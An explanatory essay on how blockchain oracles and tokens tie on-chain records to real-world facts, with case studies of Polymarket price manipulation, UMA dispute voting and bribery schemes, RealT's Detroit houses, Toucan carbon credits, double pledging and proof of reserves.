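Dai and colleagues compared trading before the contract's launch on 12 February 2026 with trading in the eight weeks after it. In the last ten seconds of each round, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the round. The rise was almost four times as large in the 6% of rounds still near even odds, where moving the price had the best chance of changing the winner. In those rounds, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds. Price moves caused by news tend to last, so the reversal suggests that the trades carried no information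 about bitcoin's value.

The study then picked out the 10% of rounds with the most lopsided final ten seconds, without looking at who won. In these 1,613 rounds, the imbalance during that time was at least 16 times the round's typical level. In ordinary rounds, a side that bettors gave less than a 10% chance ten seconds before the close won 1% of the time. When a burst of trading backed such a side, it won 34% of the time.

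Hedging would be an innocent explanation for these bursts of buying, but a poor one. A dealer who has sold many contracts that pay out if the price rises may buy bitcoin to offset the risk. But the value of a nearly decided contract hardly responds to small price movements, so the dealer would have had almost nothing to offset in the rounds that these bursts overturned. Dealers would also tend to buy gradually as their exposure grew, whereas this buying came all at once at the end.

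The study's figures for winners' gains and losers' losses are weaker evidence of manipulation than the trading pattern. It identifies 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that together made $8.2 million in the lopsided rounds and roughly broke even in the others. It counted only accounts that took part in at least five lopsided rounds and made at least $2,000 in them. This selection guarantees that the group profited in those rounds, and traders who were merely lucky in them would also have roughly broken even elsewhere.

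The best evidence came after Polymarket changed the rule. The first version of the study appeared on 30 June 2026, and a month later Polymarket announced that it would settle on an average instead of a single price. From 14 August the five-minute contract used the average over the last 60 seconds. Suppose the price is 0.03% below the opening level and a trader raises it by 0.06% for the last ten seconds. Under the old rule the price closes 0.03% above the opening level, and "up" wins. Under the new rule "up" loses, because the increase lasts for only ten of the 60 seconds and the average is still 0.02% below the opening level. To bring the average up to that level, the trader would have to raise the price three times as much or hold it up for 30 seconds.

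After the change, the extra imbalance in the last ten seconds fell to 13%, from 30% in the months just before, and it was no longer concentrated in the near-even rounds. Bursts of trading against a heavy favourite now succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in ordinary rounds. Arithmetic explains why the bursts stopped working. But traders also largely stopped making them once they were no longer profitable, which is hard to explain unless the earlier bursts were meant to affect the bets.

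### More sensors and longer averages

One could object that the contracts in these cases were badly designed, and that more sensors and longer averages would have solved the problem. For Paris, this is mostly right. The neighbouring stations did not record the spike, so a contract that used the median of three stations would have ignored it. To change the median, a cheat would have had to heat thermometers at two sites on the same evening. The bets also used the day's maximum, which a single false reading can set. Half an hour of readings 5°C too high would raise a 24-hour average by only about 0.1°C.

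Pacheco and colleagues take the idea further with a robot swarm. In their experiments, 12 small robots reported the colour of a marked landmark in an arena. In most trials, between one and four of the robots attacked the others by lying about which landmark was marked, refusing to vote, or blocking other robots' cameras and shining blue lights. Over 200 trials, the swarm rejected every proposal that began with an attacker's observation. The method works as long as attackers control no more than a third of the voting tokens. The robots should also come from different owners, so that they do not all share one maker's bias.

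More sensors protect against interference with a minority of them, but not against someone changing the thing they all measure. If an attacker had repainted the landmark, all the honest robots would have agreed on the new colour, and they would have been right. Pooling many exchanges failed to protect the bitcoin bets for the same reason, and the homeowner with a friend at the dam could defeat any number of gauges at the bridge. More sensors also help less when they share a fault, as the copied reports did in the vote on the river.

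Averaging a price over time makes it more expensive to distort, because somebody has to keep the distortion up. This gives less protection when bets are larger, because a successful push is then worth more. For a trader who already holds 10,000 one-dollar contracts, raising the chance of winning from 1% to 34% is worth $3,300 on average, so a push pays if it costs less than that. In Dai and colleagues' model, lengthening the round makes a push of a given size ever less likely to decide the result, but a large enough order can always move the price. Their data show that a 60-second average was enough protection for the sums people were betting in autumn 2026, and they found little sign that traders had begun to spread their pushes over the whole minute.

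An average can also miss a flood that the flood policy is meant to cover. The policy pays if the water rises above 4 metres at any time in March. If the river stands at 4.3 metres for two hours and at 2.5 metres for the rest of the day, the house floods, but the day's average is only 2.65 metres. A contract that used this average would be very hard to cheat, but it would not pay the homeowner. The insurer can choose a shorter window, say 20 minutes, which would still stop somebody who splashes the gauge but not the friend at the dam. How long a flood must last before it counts depends on what the policy is for, so a sensor cannot determine it.

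Averaging would not have protected the bet on Myrnohrad either, because maps cannot be averaged. A rule requiring two independent maps to agree would have helped, but honest mapmakers often disagree about a front line, so the rule would sometimes delay payment after a town had really fallen.

### A growth rate on nine blockchains

A country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces, combines more reports over a longer period than almost any other number. On 28 August 2025, the US Department of Commerce began to publish GDP data on blockchains. It computed a hash of the PDF file in which its statisticians had just announced second-quarter growth, and posted the hash to nine chains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. On some of them it also posted the growth rate, 3.3% a year. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the department was making "America's economic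 truth immutable". However, *US Puts GDP Data on the Blockchain in Trump Crypto Push* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that officials said this added another way of publishing the figure and did not replace the existing ones.

A reader can check the file in a few minutes by downloading the PDF, computing its hash and comparing the result with the hash on the chain. The Ethereum contract also stores the time of posting. If a future government quietly replaced the PDF with one that showed a different growth rate, anyone could prove that the file had changed. This is useful for official statistics, but the benefit is modest because newspapers and archives also keep copies.

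The hash does not show that the posting came from the government. The department published the contract's source code, which is about a dozen lines long, and anyone could put the same code on Ethereum with a different number in it. Readers know which contract is official because the department's website lists the addresses, so they are relying on an ordinary government web page. That page mistakenly attributes the 3.3% to "July 2025", when the figure is for April to June.

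The growth rate itself depends on the statisticians' work. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) is the release that the department hashed. Its technical notes list some of the sources for its latest changes, including a Census Bureau survey of service companies, construction spending, registrations of light trucks and the research budgets of listed companies. The notes also cite a table of the assumptions behind the estimate. To know whether 3.3% is right, a reader has to judge whether the surveys reached the right companies, the companies answered truthfully and the assumptions were sensible.

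Readers also depend on the people who handle the numbers before publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Security and Release Procedures* (2025) restrict employees to the information they need for their own part of the estimate. Rules like this make it harder for an insider to leak a figure to traders. But if someone with enough authority had made the statisticians write a higher number, the hash would still have matched the file.

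The bureau treated 3.3% as provisional, having first estimated growth at 3.0%. On 25 September, four weeks after the blockchain posting, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) raised the figure to 3.8%, mainly because new survey data showed that consumers had spent more on services. Nobody had tampered with the data, and 3.3% remains an accurate record of the bureau's August estimate. A bet that growth had passed 3.5% would have lost in August and won in September, so its terms would have had to specify which estimate counted. The contract on Ethereum still holds 3.3%, because its code has no function for changing the number.

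## Paying people to report the truth

A signature shows who sent a report but gives that person no reason to be honest. Several blockchain projects have tried to encourage honesty with money. A contract can't simply pay the reporters who are right about whether the river flooded, because it would need the correct answer first, and the reports are meant to provide that answer. These projects therefore pay reporters for agreeing with one another, on the theory that strangers who want to agree will find it easiest to tell the truth.

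### The answer everyone expects

In *SchellingCoin* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, explains the theory with a puzzle. Two prisoners in separate rooms get the same list of eight numbers and go free only if they choose the same one. Seven are numbers like 76,241 and 132,156, and the other is 100,000. If the prisoners chose at random, they would match one time in eight. But most people pick 100,000, because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to notice that too. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

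Buterin argues that the truth is perhaps the strongest Schelling point. A thousand strangers can give nearly the same temperature for Berlin by looking at thermometers, but they would have to agree beforehand to give the same false one. Detectives rely on this when they question suspects separately.

In the scheme, each participant first sends the contract a single hash of their answer combined with their address. The hash conceals the answer so that nobody can copy it, and including the address stops anyone from passing off another person's hash as their own. An answer with few plausible values, such as a water level, also needs a random number in the hash, because otherwise anyone could hash every likely level until one matched. In the next block the participants reveal their answers, and the contract checks them against the hashes. It then sorts the answers, takes the middle one as the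 result and pays everyone whose answer falls in the middle half.

A yes-or-no question makes the incentives easier to see. Suppose that the river stayed low all March and the contract pays $10 to each reporter who sides with the majority. One of the reporters, Dana, can earn these amounts:

| | Most others report "no flood" (true) | Most others report "flood" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Dana reports "no flood" | $10 | $0 |
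| Dana reports "flood" | $0 | $10 |

If Dana expects the others to be honest, honesty earns her $10 and a lie earns nothing. If she expects them to report a flood, she earns $10 by reporting one too. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria because nobody can earn more by changing only their own answer. The payments are the same in each, so they encourage honesty only if the reporters expect it of one another.

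Buterin saw that someone might change those expectations. Someone with 49% of the votes could announce that they would vote for a false answer, and others might follow for fear of ending up in the minority. Someone with only 1% could announce a false answer and offer a tiny bonus to anyone else who gave it. In theory everyone should then give the false answer, since it pays slightly more. Buterin called the 1% case absurd in practice, because it would take a huge feat of coordination to move people away from the answer that everyone already expects. He did not claim to know where between 1% and 49% the danger began.

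Reporters who also hold contracts that depend on the result can cheat on a smaller scale. If the true price of ether is $2,000, they might report $2,002, which raises the median slightly while keeping them in the middle half of answers, where reporters are paid. Others who expect this will adjust their answers to match. Rounding the price to two significant digits would remove most of the temptation. So would asking for the last price on one named exchange at one exact time, but then the result depends entirely on that exchange.

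### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Ten months later, Buterin took bribery more seriously in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), which describes an attack he credits to Andrew Miller. The bribe is the ordinary reward, P, plus a small extra amount, epsilon. In Dana's case, the attacker promises that if the majority reports no flood, everyone who reported a flood will receive $11. If the majority reports a flood, the attacker pays nothing.

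| | Most others report "no flood" (true) | Most others report "flood" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Dana reports "no flood" | $10 | $0 |
| Dana reports "flood" | $11 | $10 |

Dana and every other reporter now earn more by reporting a flood, whatever the others do. The majority therefore reports a flood, the contract pays them the ordinary $10 each, and the attacker owes nothing. The bonus from the owner of 1% was weak because anyone who took it still lost the reward if the others stayed honest. This attacker covers that loss, so the bribe should tempt even a reporter who is sure that the attack will fail.

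The bribe works only if reporters believe the attacker will pay, so the attacker can lock the money in a smart contract that pays automatically. With 1,000 reporters, the attacker pays at most $5,489, which happens if 499 take the bribe and the true answer still wins. That is less than the $10,000 that a single flood policy pays.

Paul Sztorc's remedy, which Buterin discusses, is to require large deposits from reporters and to take more from the minority the closer the vote is. If each reporter stands to lose $1,000 in a close vote, the bribe has to exceed $1,010, and the attacker needs to have about $504,000. But if the attacker has that much and the reporters believe the attacker, the attacker still pays nothing.

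Reporters would also struggle to exploit the attacker by splitting their votes. If 51% told the truth and 49% took the bribe, the truth would win and the attacker would have to pay, but each of the honest 51% would earn $10 and could earn $11 by switching. Once a few of them switched, the lie would win. Letting the next round of reporters judge the current one does not solve the problem either, because reporters who expect an attacker to buy some future round have a reason to go along with the attacker in every round before it.

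The table may still be a poor guide to what people do. Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining has the same structure. Miners at the time earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the winning chain and nothing for one on a losing chain, so an attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who mined on a rival chain that went on to lose. Bitcoin has survived this flaw, perhaps because enough miners care about more than immediate profit that attackers doubt they would succeed. Voting schemes may survive for the same reason, but they would then depend partly on the reporters' goodwill, which the payments were supposed to make unnecessary.

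### Comparing answers across questions

Economists have designed payments that make some shared lies less attractive. Many belong to a family called peer prediction, which scores each person's reports against other people's. A simple version uses many questions at once. In an invented example, two reporters cover many rivers, half of which flood, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. Each earns a point when their answers for the same river match. Each loses a point when one's answer for that river matches the other's answer for a different river, chosen at random.

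Two honest reporters agree about the same river 82% of the time and about different rivers 50% of the time, so each earns the difference, an average of 0.32 points per question. If both skip checking and always answer "flood", they agree as often on different rivers as on the same one and earn nothing. A reporter who lies while the other is honest loses an average of 0.32 points per question. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium and earns more than always answering "flood", even though the contract has no independent record of which rivers flooded.

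But if both reporters reverse every answer, they match as often as honest reporters do and earn the same 0.32 points. Two reporters who copy their answers from the same website earn more. They always agree about the same river and agree about different rivers half the time, so they earn 0.5 points each without visiting any river, whether or not the website is right.

Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark's (2026) survey of blockchain betting markets, *SoK*, reports that nobody uses schemes of this general kind in practice, despite their formal guarantees. One reason is that they are complicated to run. They are also vulnerable to a person who opens several accounts, and can fail when voters share a source.

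### What a liar stands to lose

A cruder safeguard is to ensure that a liar has more to lose than to gain. Reporters put up a stake, which the system takes if they help to pass a false result. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for this to work. Let W be the total stake behind a vote, α the share of it that an attacker needs to decide the result, and π the most that anyone could gain from a false result. An attack cannot be profitable if αW ≥ π, so the total stake has to be at least π/α.

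Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false result is worth $1 million and 65% of the stake decides the vote. To make an attack unprofitable, the voters must stake at least $1.54 million. If they stake $2 million, an attacker has to risk $1.3 million to gain $1 million. If they stake only $1 million, the attacker risks $650,000 and comes out $350,000 ahead even after losing it. Using the same stake to back several votes can also make an attack profitable. An attacker who falsifies three such results at once with the same $1.3 million gains $3 million but can lose the stake only once.

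The calculation assumes that a successful attacker loses the stake. But a contract that takes the majority's answer as the truth can only fine the minority, and a successful attacker is in the majority. If voting rights come from a tradable token, the attacker may still lose money, because the token's price may fall when people stop trusting the vote.

UMA, the token-voting service that settles many of Polymarket's bets, relies partly on this. In an older design document, UMA aimed to keep the price of 51% of the tokens above the profit from corrupting the vote. But a buyer still owns the tokens afterwards, so someone who spends $2 million on tokens to gain $1 million from a false result loses money only if the price then falls by more than half.

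### How Polymarket settles a disputed bet

UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a reported answer unless someone pays a deposit to dispute it. Polymarket moved to UMA in 2022, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The procedure that Polymarket publishes has four steps:

1. Once the outcome is known, anyone may propose an answer and put down a deposit, typically $750.
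2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the answer with a deposit of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward.
3. A first dispute starts a new round of proposals. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's token, and anyone can submit evidence in a chat room for a day or two.
4. The holders vote with the tokens they have staked. As UMA explains, they have 24 hours to send a hidden vote and another 24 to reveal it.

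An undisputed bet settles about two hours after the proposal, while a disputed one takes four to six days. According to Kota, about 1.5% of UMA proposals are disputed. Polymarket told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Webull, that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. In a newer version that the security firm OpenZeppelin audited, only an approved party can finalise undisputed answers, but disputes still go to the token holders.

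The main protection for most bets, then, is that somebody is watching. Once a result is known, contracts on the losing side cost almost nothing. Suppose someone buys 10,000 of them for a cent each and proposes the false answer. If it passes, they make $9,900. If someone disputes it successfully, they lose the $750 deposit and the $100 they spent. This is profitable on average if the false answer passes more than about 8% of the time.

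People who hold the winning contracts have good reason to check for a wrong result, because they could lose their whole payout, but they may be asleep when one is proposed. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* discusses a bet on a baseball game that settled wrongly and warns that the process relies on someone being available to dispute a bad proposal.

UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the voting rules as of the current system's launch in 2023. At least five million tokens must take part, and 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer, or the question rolls over to the next round. Voters who miss a vote or back the losing answer forfeit 0.1% of their stake to those who backed the winning answer. This penalty is very small compared with what a voter could win from a bet. For example, a voter with $100,000 in staked tokens would lose $100 for backing the losing answer, but could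 win $5,000 by swinging the vote if they had bet that amount on the same question.

### Who the voters are

An attacker would not have to bribe many people. When Rahman and colleagues measured UMA's votes, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of them. The 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question. The top five together could block any decision, because no answer could reach 65% without them. Concentration among people could be higher or lower than these figures, because one person may own several wallets and one wallet may vote on behalf of a pool of owners.

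In May 2026 several news organisations examined the voters who settle Polymarket disputes. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) reported on an analysis of blockchain data for the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the summary in The Defiant (2026), the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five at least one voter had bet on the result. A Bloomberg analysis found that nine anonymous wallets had great influence over the most contested bets. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that users and experts question how transparent the process is and whether they can trust it.

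Barron's (2026) randomly sampled 50 bets that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet on the question. That share is much larger than the *Journal*'s one in five, perhaps because the two teams covered different periods or matched wallets to accounts differently. All of these voters voted the way they had bet. This does not prove that the bets decided the votes, because a person who believes that the answer is no may both bet on no and vote for it. One voter, known as Scout, told the *Journal* that he routinely bets on disputes he helps to resolve, and defended the practice.

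Barron's describes a case in which the betting odds seemed to move because a voter with roughly a tenth of the votes announced a "yes" vote in the chat room. UMA keeps votes hidden until the reveal stage, but it cannot stop large holders from announcing their vote. Buterin had noticed this weakness in 2014.

Such announcements matter less when the question has an obvious answer. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that many disputed questions, and perhaps most, have no obvious answer, because parties who could see the right answer would settle without paying for a decision. UMA's records fit this argument only partly. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 of UMA's votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. Voters can often check this by reading a date. These disputes reach a vote because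 any stranger can propose an answer, whereas the parties to a lawsuit can agree between themselves. The other votes include disputes about what the words of a bet mean, where voters may have no obvious answer to converge on.

### The minerals bet

In March 2025 the voters gave a wrong answer to a question that anyone could have checked. Polymarket's customers were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The bet had drawn about $7 million in trades, according to Liu and colleagues. Somebody proposed "yes" as the answer, although the two countries had reached no agreement that met the bet's terms. Somebody else disputed it, and the question went to UMA's token holders. It was too early to settle the bet, and the voters could have said so, as they do in most disputes, but they chose "yes". Each "yes" contract paid a dollar, and the "no"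 contracts became worthless.

Polymarket called this an "unprecedented" attack by a UMA whale, meaning someone with a very large holding of tokens, according to a report in The Block that Liu and colleagues cite. A whale can bring about such a result with less than 65% of the tokens. Rahman and colleagues suggest that voters may be afraid to back the truth once large holders have visibly voted for a false answer. As Dana's first table shows, a voter who is convinced that "yes" will win expects to lose money by voting against it, however clear the evidence is.

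The $7 million overstates what an attacker could have gained, because it counts a contract again each time somebody resells it. But UMA's penalties did nothing to reduce that gain, because under its rules voters lost part of their stake if they had not voted "yes", including any who had correctly answered "too early".

The customers who lost could not appeal within the system. The Defiant notes that Polymarket cannot override UMA. UMA has an emergency procedure that bypasses the vote, but designed it for internal failures, such as a fault in the voting software.

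### Reviewers above the voters

Liu and colleagues propose a protocol that adds such an appeal. Disputed bets still go to a vote, but the protocol first estimates how much somebody could gain from a false result and works out how much stake the vote needs. Voters commit stake to particular bets, and a vote goes ahead only if they have committed enough. The result settles the bet at once, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a period (48 hours in their simulation). Until it is released, anyone who thinks the result is false can put down a deposit and appeal to a second tier of trusted reviewers. If the reviewers agree that the result is false, the voters who backed it lose their stake, which goes to the people they harmed.

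The paper proves that no group of voters can profit from a false result, whatever bets they hold, if each vote has a stake of at least π/α behind it and no voter uses the same stake to back too many votes. To check the second condition, the protocol divides the stake that each vote requires among its voters in proportion to what they have committed. It then adds up each voter's shares and compares the total with what that voter owns. If a voter who owns $1 million is the only backer of two votes that need $600,000 each, one vote has to wait because together they require $1.2 million.

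The threat of review would also stop the free bribe. In Dana's second table, the attacker pays nothing if the bribe succeeds because the contract rewards the winning side. Under this protocol, a bribed majority would win the vote and then lose its stake. The attacker would have to compensate the voters for that loss, which would cost at least as much as the false result was worth.

Liu and colleagues tested the design on 3,029 past Polymarket disputes, using the actual stakes of UMA's voters. They assumed that an attacker could gain all the money still riding on a bet, which is cautious because an attacker would rarely hold all the contracts on one side. In 24 disputes, the voters' combined stake was too small to meet the requirement. These were less than 1% of the total, but they involved the largest bets relative to the stake available at the time. On some dates, the voters could not have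 secured a bet of $5 million, so their combined stake must have been worth less than $7.7 million.

For the other disputes, the simulation calculated how large a reward would persuade enough voters to take part. Voting records do not show how much effort voters spend on checking, so the paper assumes three average costs: 20 cents for a check with the help of an AI model, $1 for about five minutes of a person's time, and $4 for about 20 minutes. In 99% of disputes, the reward needed was at most about $20, $120 or $480 respectively. All three are less than the $750 deposit that the loser of a dispute usually forfeits. But the reward rises in proportion to the cost, so if checking a hard question took an hour, the $480 reward would become about $1,440.

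UMA's voters often deal with several disputes at once, and a more cautious version of the protocol designed for such batches costs more. With five minutes of checking per dispute, half of the batches needed less than $13 in rewards, but covering 99% of them took about $1,000.

The rewards are low partly because one or a few voters with large stakes can often supply all the backing a vote needs. The protocol therefore does nothing to spread votes more widely. It can tolerate a few dominant voters only if the reviewers do their job, because those voters would then lose their stake if they passed a false result.

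The proof assumes that every question has a definite right answer and that voters who take part learn what it is. It also assumes that somebody challenges every manipulated result in time and that the reviewers then judge it correctly. If the reviewers are mistaken or corrupt, they will take the stakes of honest voters, and penalties meant to deter lying will discourage honest voting. Liu and colleagues concede, by relying on reviewers, that voters' stakes alone cannot secure the truth. Somebody outside the vote has to decide which answer was true, and everyone else has to trust that decision.

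These reviewers would still have much less to do than the staff of Kalshi, who settle all of that exchange's bets. After a vote, the reviewers would see only the results that somebody challenged, and they could not reverse them. A customer who wrongly lost a bet could recover money only from the voters' stakes. When a bet is too large for those stakes to cover, as in the 24 disputes, the protocol can skip the vote and send the question straight to the reviewers. They alone would then decide some of the bets on which a false answer would be worth the most.

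## Records that stand for goods, land and reserves

A record that stands for a house or a bank deposit has to stay accurate for as long as people rely on it, whereas a bet on a flood is over once somebody settles it. Companies now sell tokens, which are transferable entries on a blockchain, that stand for such assets. Cong, Mayer and Rabetti (2026), in *Tokenizing Real-World Assets*, point out that most of these tokens depend on somebody outside the blockchain to hold the asset and on ordinary law to enforce the token owner's claim.

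The link between an entry and the thing it stands for can fail in three ways. The entry may be false from the start, the thing may change after someone records it, or people may record or pledge the same thing twice, so that different owners or lenders have entries for it.

### One bottle of wine

Suppose a winery attaches a chip to a bottle and creates a token that reads "bottle 212 of 3,000, estate-grown, 2019". If a worker filled the bottle with cheaper wine from another region, the token's description is false from the start, even though the chip and the token both come from the winery.

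Genuine wine can still spoil if its container sits in a hot port for a week. The winery's entry was true when it was made, and the ledger does not change when the wine spoils. A sensor in the crate that signs its temperature readings would help, within the limits of any sensor. A thief could also take the bottle from the warehouse while the token stays in the owner's account.

The owner might then borrow money against the bottle, and the lender would mark the token as pledged. The owner could still pledge the same bottle to a second lender in a paper contract if that lender never looks at the ledger. A dishonest warehouse could also create a second claim on the bottle by issuing another token for it on a different blockchain. The original token would look the same to a buyer whether or not either of these had happened.

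The chip helps with only some of this. The simplest tag is a printed code, which anyone can photograph and print on other bottles. A chip is much harder to copy because it holds a secret key. The buyer's phone sends the chip a random number, the chip computes a reply from that number and its secret key, and the phone or the winery's server checks the reply. A forger cannot reuse an old reply because the number is new each time.

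A correct reply shows that the winery's chip is close to the phone, but not what the chip is attached to. Somebody could move it from an empty bottle to a full one. To prevent this, the winery can run a thin wire from the chip across the cork, so that pulling the cork breaks the circuit. The wire doesn't stop someone from drawing the wine out through a fine needle, or the winery from filling the bottle with the wrong wine. The surest way to check the wine is to open the bottle, which uses up what the buyer paid for.

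### Thirty-nine houses in Detroit

Houses should be easier to match to a blockchain record, since they don't move and the county already registers their owners. RealT, a company in Florida, typically sets up a separate company to own each house and sells shares in that company as tokens. The nodes check only who holds the token, so an investor's claim depends on three links they don't check: the token stands for a share in the company, the company holds the deed, and the deed covers the house.

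In July 2023 RealT began selling tokens for 39 houses in Detroit. Outlier Media's *Crypto real estate company RealT collected millions from investors for Detroit properties* (2025) reports that investors paid more than $2.72 million for the tokens, while the seller of the houses said RealT had agreed to buy them for $1.1 million. RealT told investors that it completes a purchase after enough tokens sell. It had sold all the tokens by March 2024, but in July 2025 the deeds still named the seller as the owner. RealT blamed the seller for missing documents and said it had already paid 80% of the price, which the seller disputed. RealT claimed that its token holders were legal owners, but the investors in these 39 houses had never legally owned them.

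The reporters also checked all 25 properties RealT had offered in January 2025. RealT had reported 24 of them as occupied, but postal data showed 14 vacant. Some tenants may have left between the two dates, but probably not enough to explain the difference. County records listed RealT as the owner of only three. RealT said title problems were delaying the transfers.

Other houses deteriorated after RealT sold their tokens. By March 2026, according to Outlier Media's *The model no longer works* (2026), the company had stopped almost all payouts to investors, and nearly all its tokens were selling for far less than their original price. RealT's lawyer blamed the city, which had sued over the state of the houses and obtained an order that put the rent into a fund for repairs. In April a judge approved an agreement that gave an outside manager control of about 700 properties, with the power to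 sell or demolish them. Outlier Media's *Crypto real estate company cedes control of portfolio to third party* (2026) reports that the city's lawyer expected about 50 demolitions, which RealT disputed. In a later ruling, a judge found a duplex uninhabitable. An engineer estimated that restoring it would cost about $200,000, according to Law360's *Detroit Judge Orders RealToken Tenant Out Of Unsafe Home*. If the manager demolishes a house, its tokens will still exist and holders can still trade them.

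### Old carbon credits

A carbon credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the air. Whether the project did so depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Most buyers rely on a registry such as Verra, which sets rules for projects and issues the credits.

In October 2021 people began using a service called Toucan to move Verra's carbon credits onto a blockchain. They first marked each credit as retired in Verra's registry, which normally means that somebody has used it, and named a blockchain account as the beneficiary. Toucan then issued a token for the credit. Retiring the credit first addresses double recording, because nobody can sell a retired credit again on Verra's registry. Toucan relied on Verra for the quality of the credits and accepted those dated 2008 or later.

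In *Zombies on the blockchain*, an analysis for the non-profit CarbonPlan, Badgley and Cullenward (2022) used Verra's database to trace the 21.6 million credits that had moved by April 2022. They called a project a "zombie" if nobody had publicly retired any of its credits in the two years before Toucan users did, or if more than 95% of its retirements had gone through Toucan. Zombie projects supplied 28% of the credits, or 6 million tonnes. One was a Chinese hydropower plant that had run since 2006 but had no recorded retirements until December 2021. Toucan users then retired more than 2 million of its credits in just over three months.

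Age was an even more common problem. The analysis found that 99.9% of the credits came from projects that had started earning credits before 2016, and the international scheme for airline emissions excludes such projects. About 85% of the credits would also have failed to meet a cut-off date in the trading rules under the Paris Agreement.

None of these figures measures emissions, and a credit can lack buyers for reasons other than quality. But prices may explain why people converted the old credits into tokens. In mid-2021 credits from renewable energy projects sold for $1 to $2, while Toucan's tokens sold for $5 to $8 when they appeared later that year. Anyone with unwanted credits could make money by converting them, and Toucan's rule treated doubtful and good credits alike. KlimaDAO, a group that held many of the tokens, published a more favourable analysis. Cullenward (2022), in *A response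 to KlimaDAO's analysis of Base Carbon Tonne tokens*, replied that none of KlimaDAO's data rebutted the finding about old, low-quality projects.

Toucan answered, correctly, that the established carbon market already had these problems. But converting credits into tokens created a new market for those that had found no buyers. Verra later banned turning retired credits into tokens.

### One loan and two lenders

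Double pledging is the failure a blockchain can best prevent, since Bitcoin's nodes already stop people from spending a coin twice. A contract can accept one first claim on each token and reject any later one.

Lenders have good reason to want this. Manatt's *MFS's Collapse Refuels Double-Pledging Concerns Within the Private Credit Industry* describes allegations that MFS, a British property lender with a shortfall of about £930 million, had pledged the same assets to more than one lender. Similar allegations followed the bankruptcies of two American companies, First Brands and Tricolor. None of the three companies had turned the assets into tokens.

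Figure, an American company, has put $16.9 billion of home-equity loans on a blockchain, according to Cong and colleagues. In Crowdfund Insider's *Figure CEO Explains Why Blockchain's "Truth over Trust" Model Makes Tricolor-style Failure*, the company says that its ledger leaves "no opportunity for double pledging", and its chief executive says that a transaction missing from the blockchain is void. The blockchain's nodes can prevent the same token from being pledged twice, but they cannot detect whether two tokens stand for the same loan. Contracts and courts determine whether a pledge made on paper is void.

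An opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2025) proposes a shared ledger to replace the more than 50 separate American databases in which lenders register their claims. Much of the benefit would come from having one register, whatever technology it used. Most American mortgage companies already use a central registry called MERS. National Mortgage News' *Double-pledging risk* calls this one of the biggest reasons double pledging is less likely for mortgages on family homes, but quotes a technology executive who says the system "cannot wholly prevent it". The law firm CMS advises lenders to have the collateral verified independently as well.

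### Proof of reserves

A company that holds bitcoin for its customers can prove more than a winery can, because the coins exist on the ledger itself. Suppose an exchange owes 5 coins to Alice, 2 to Bob, 3 to Carol and 6 to Dana, which makes 16. It can publish a proof of reserves in four steps:

1. The exchange lists its addresses and signs a message containing today's date with the private key of each one. Anyone can check the signatures and look up the balances, which come to 17 coins.
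2. It hashes each customer's account name and balance together with a random number that hides the name. It then combines the hashes in pairs, adding the balances as it goes. Alice and Bob's pair has a total of 7, and Carol and Dana's has 9. Combining the pairs produces a single top hash with a total of 16, which the exchange publishes.
3. Alice receives her own random number, Bob's hash and balance without his name, and the hash and total for the other pair. She recomputes the top hash. If it matches the published one, the total of 16 includes her 5 coins.
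4. Everyone can see that 17 is more than 16.

This structure is called a hash tree. With a million customers, Alice would need only about 20 hashes besides her own. But she can check only her own place in the tree. If the exchange left Dana out, the total would fall to 10, and only Dana could discover the omission. If each customer has a 5% chance of checking and the exchange leaves out 100 of them, the chance that nobody notices is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A dishonest exchange would therefore leave out customers who have not logged in for years.

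Even if every customer checks the tree, the exchange may have other debts. Suppose it borrowed 10 of its 17 coins yesterday and must return them tomorrow. Its signatures are valid because it controls the coins today, but they cannot prove that nobody else has a claim on them. The tree correctly lists every customer, but it leaves out the lender, who is not a customer. The exchange has only 7 coins of its own to cover the 16 it owes customers. Surprise proofs would make short loans less useful, but they would not reveal a loan that lasts for years or a debt in dollars.

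### The dollars behind TrueUSD

Dollars in a bank are even harder to verify, because the depositor has no key that proves control of them to the public. TrueUSD is a stablecoin, a token meant to be worth one dollar because its issuer holds a dollar for each token. Anyone can count the tokens on the blockchain, but they have to rely on someone to report how many dollars the issuer holds.

In September 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the original issuer, TrueCoin, and a sister company, TrustToken, with defrauding investors. Its complaint, SEC (2024), describes "real-time" reports from accounting firms that compared the number of tokens with the money backing them. The report for 2 December 2020 showed 302.1 million tokens and about $332.5 million in trust accounts. According to a footnote, the money included safe investments that the issuer could readily turn into cash.

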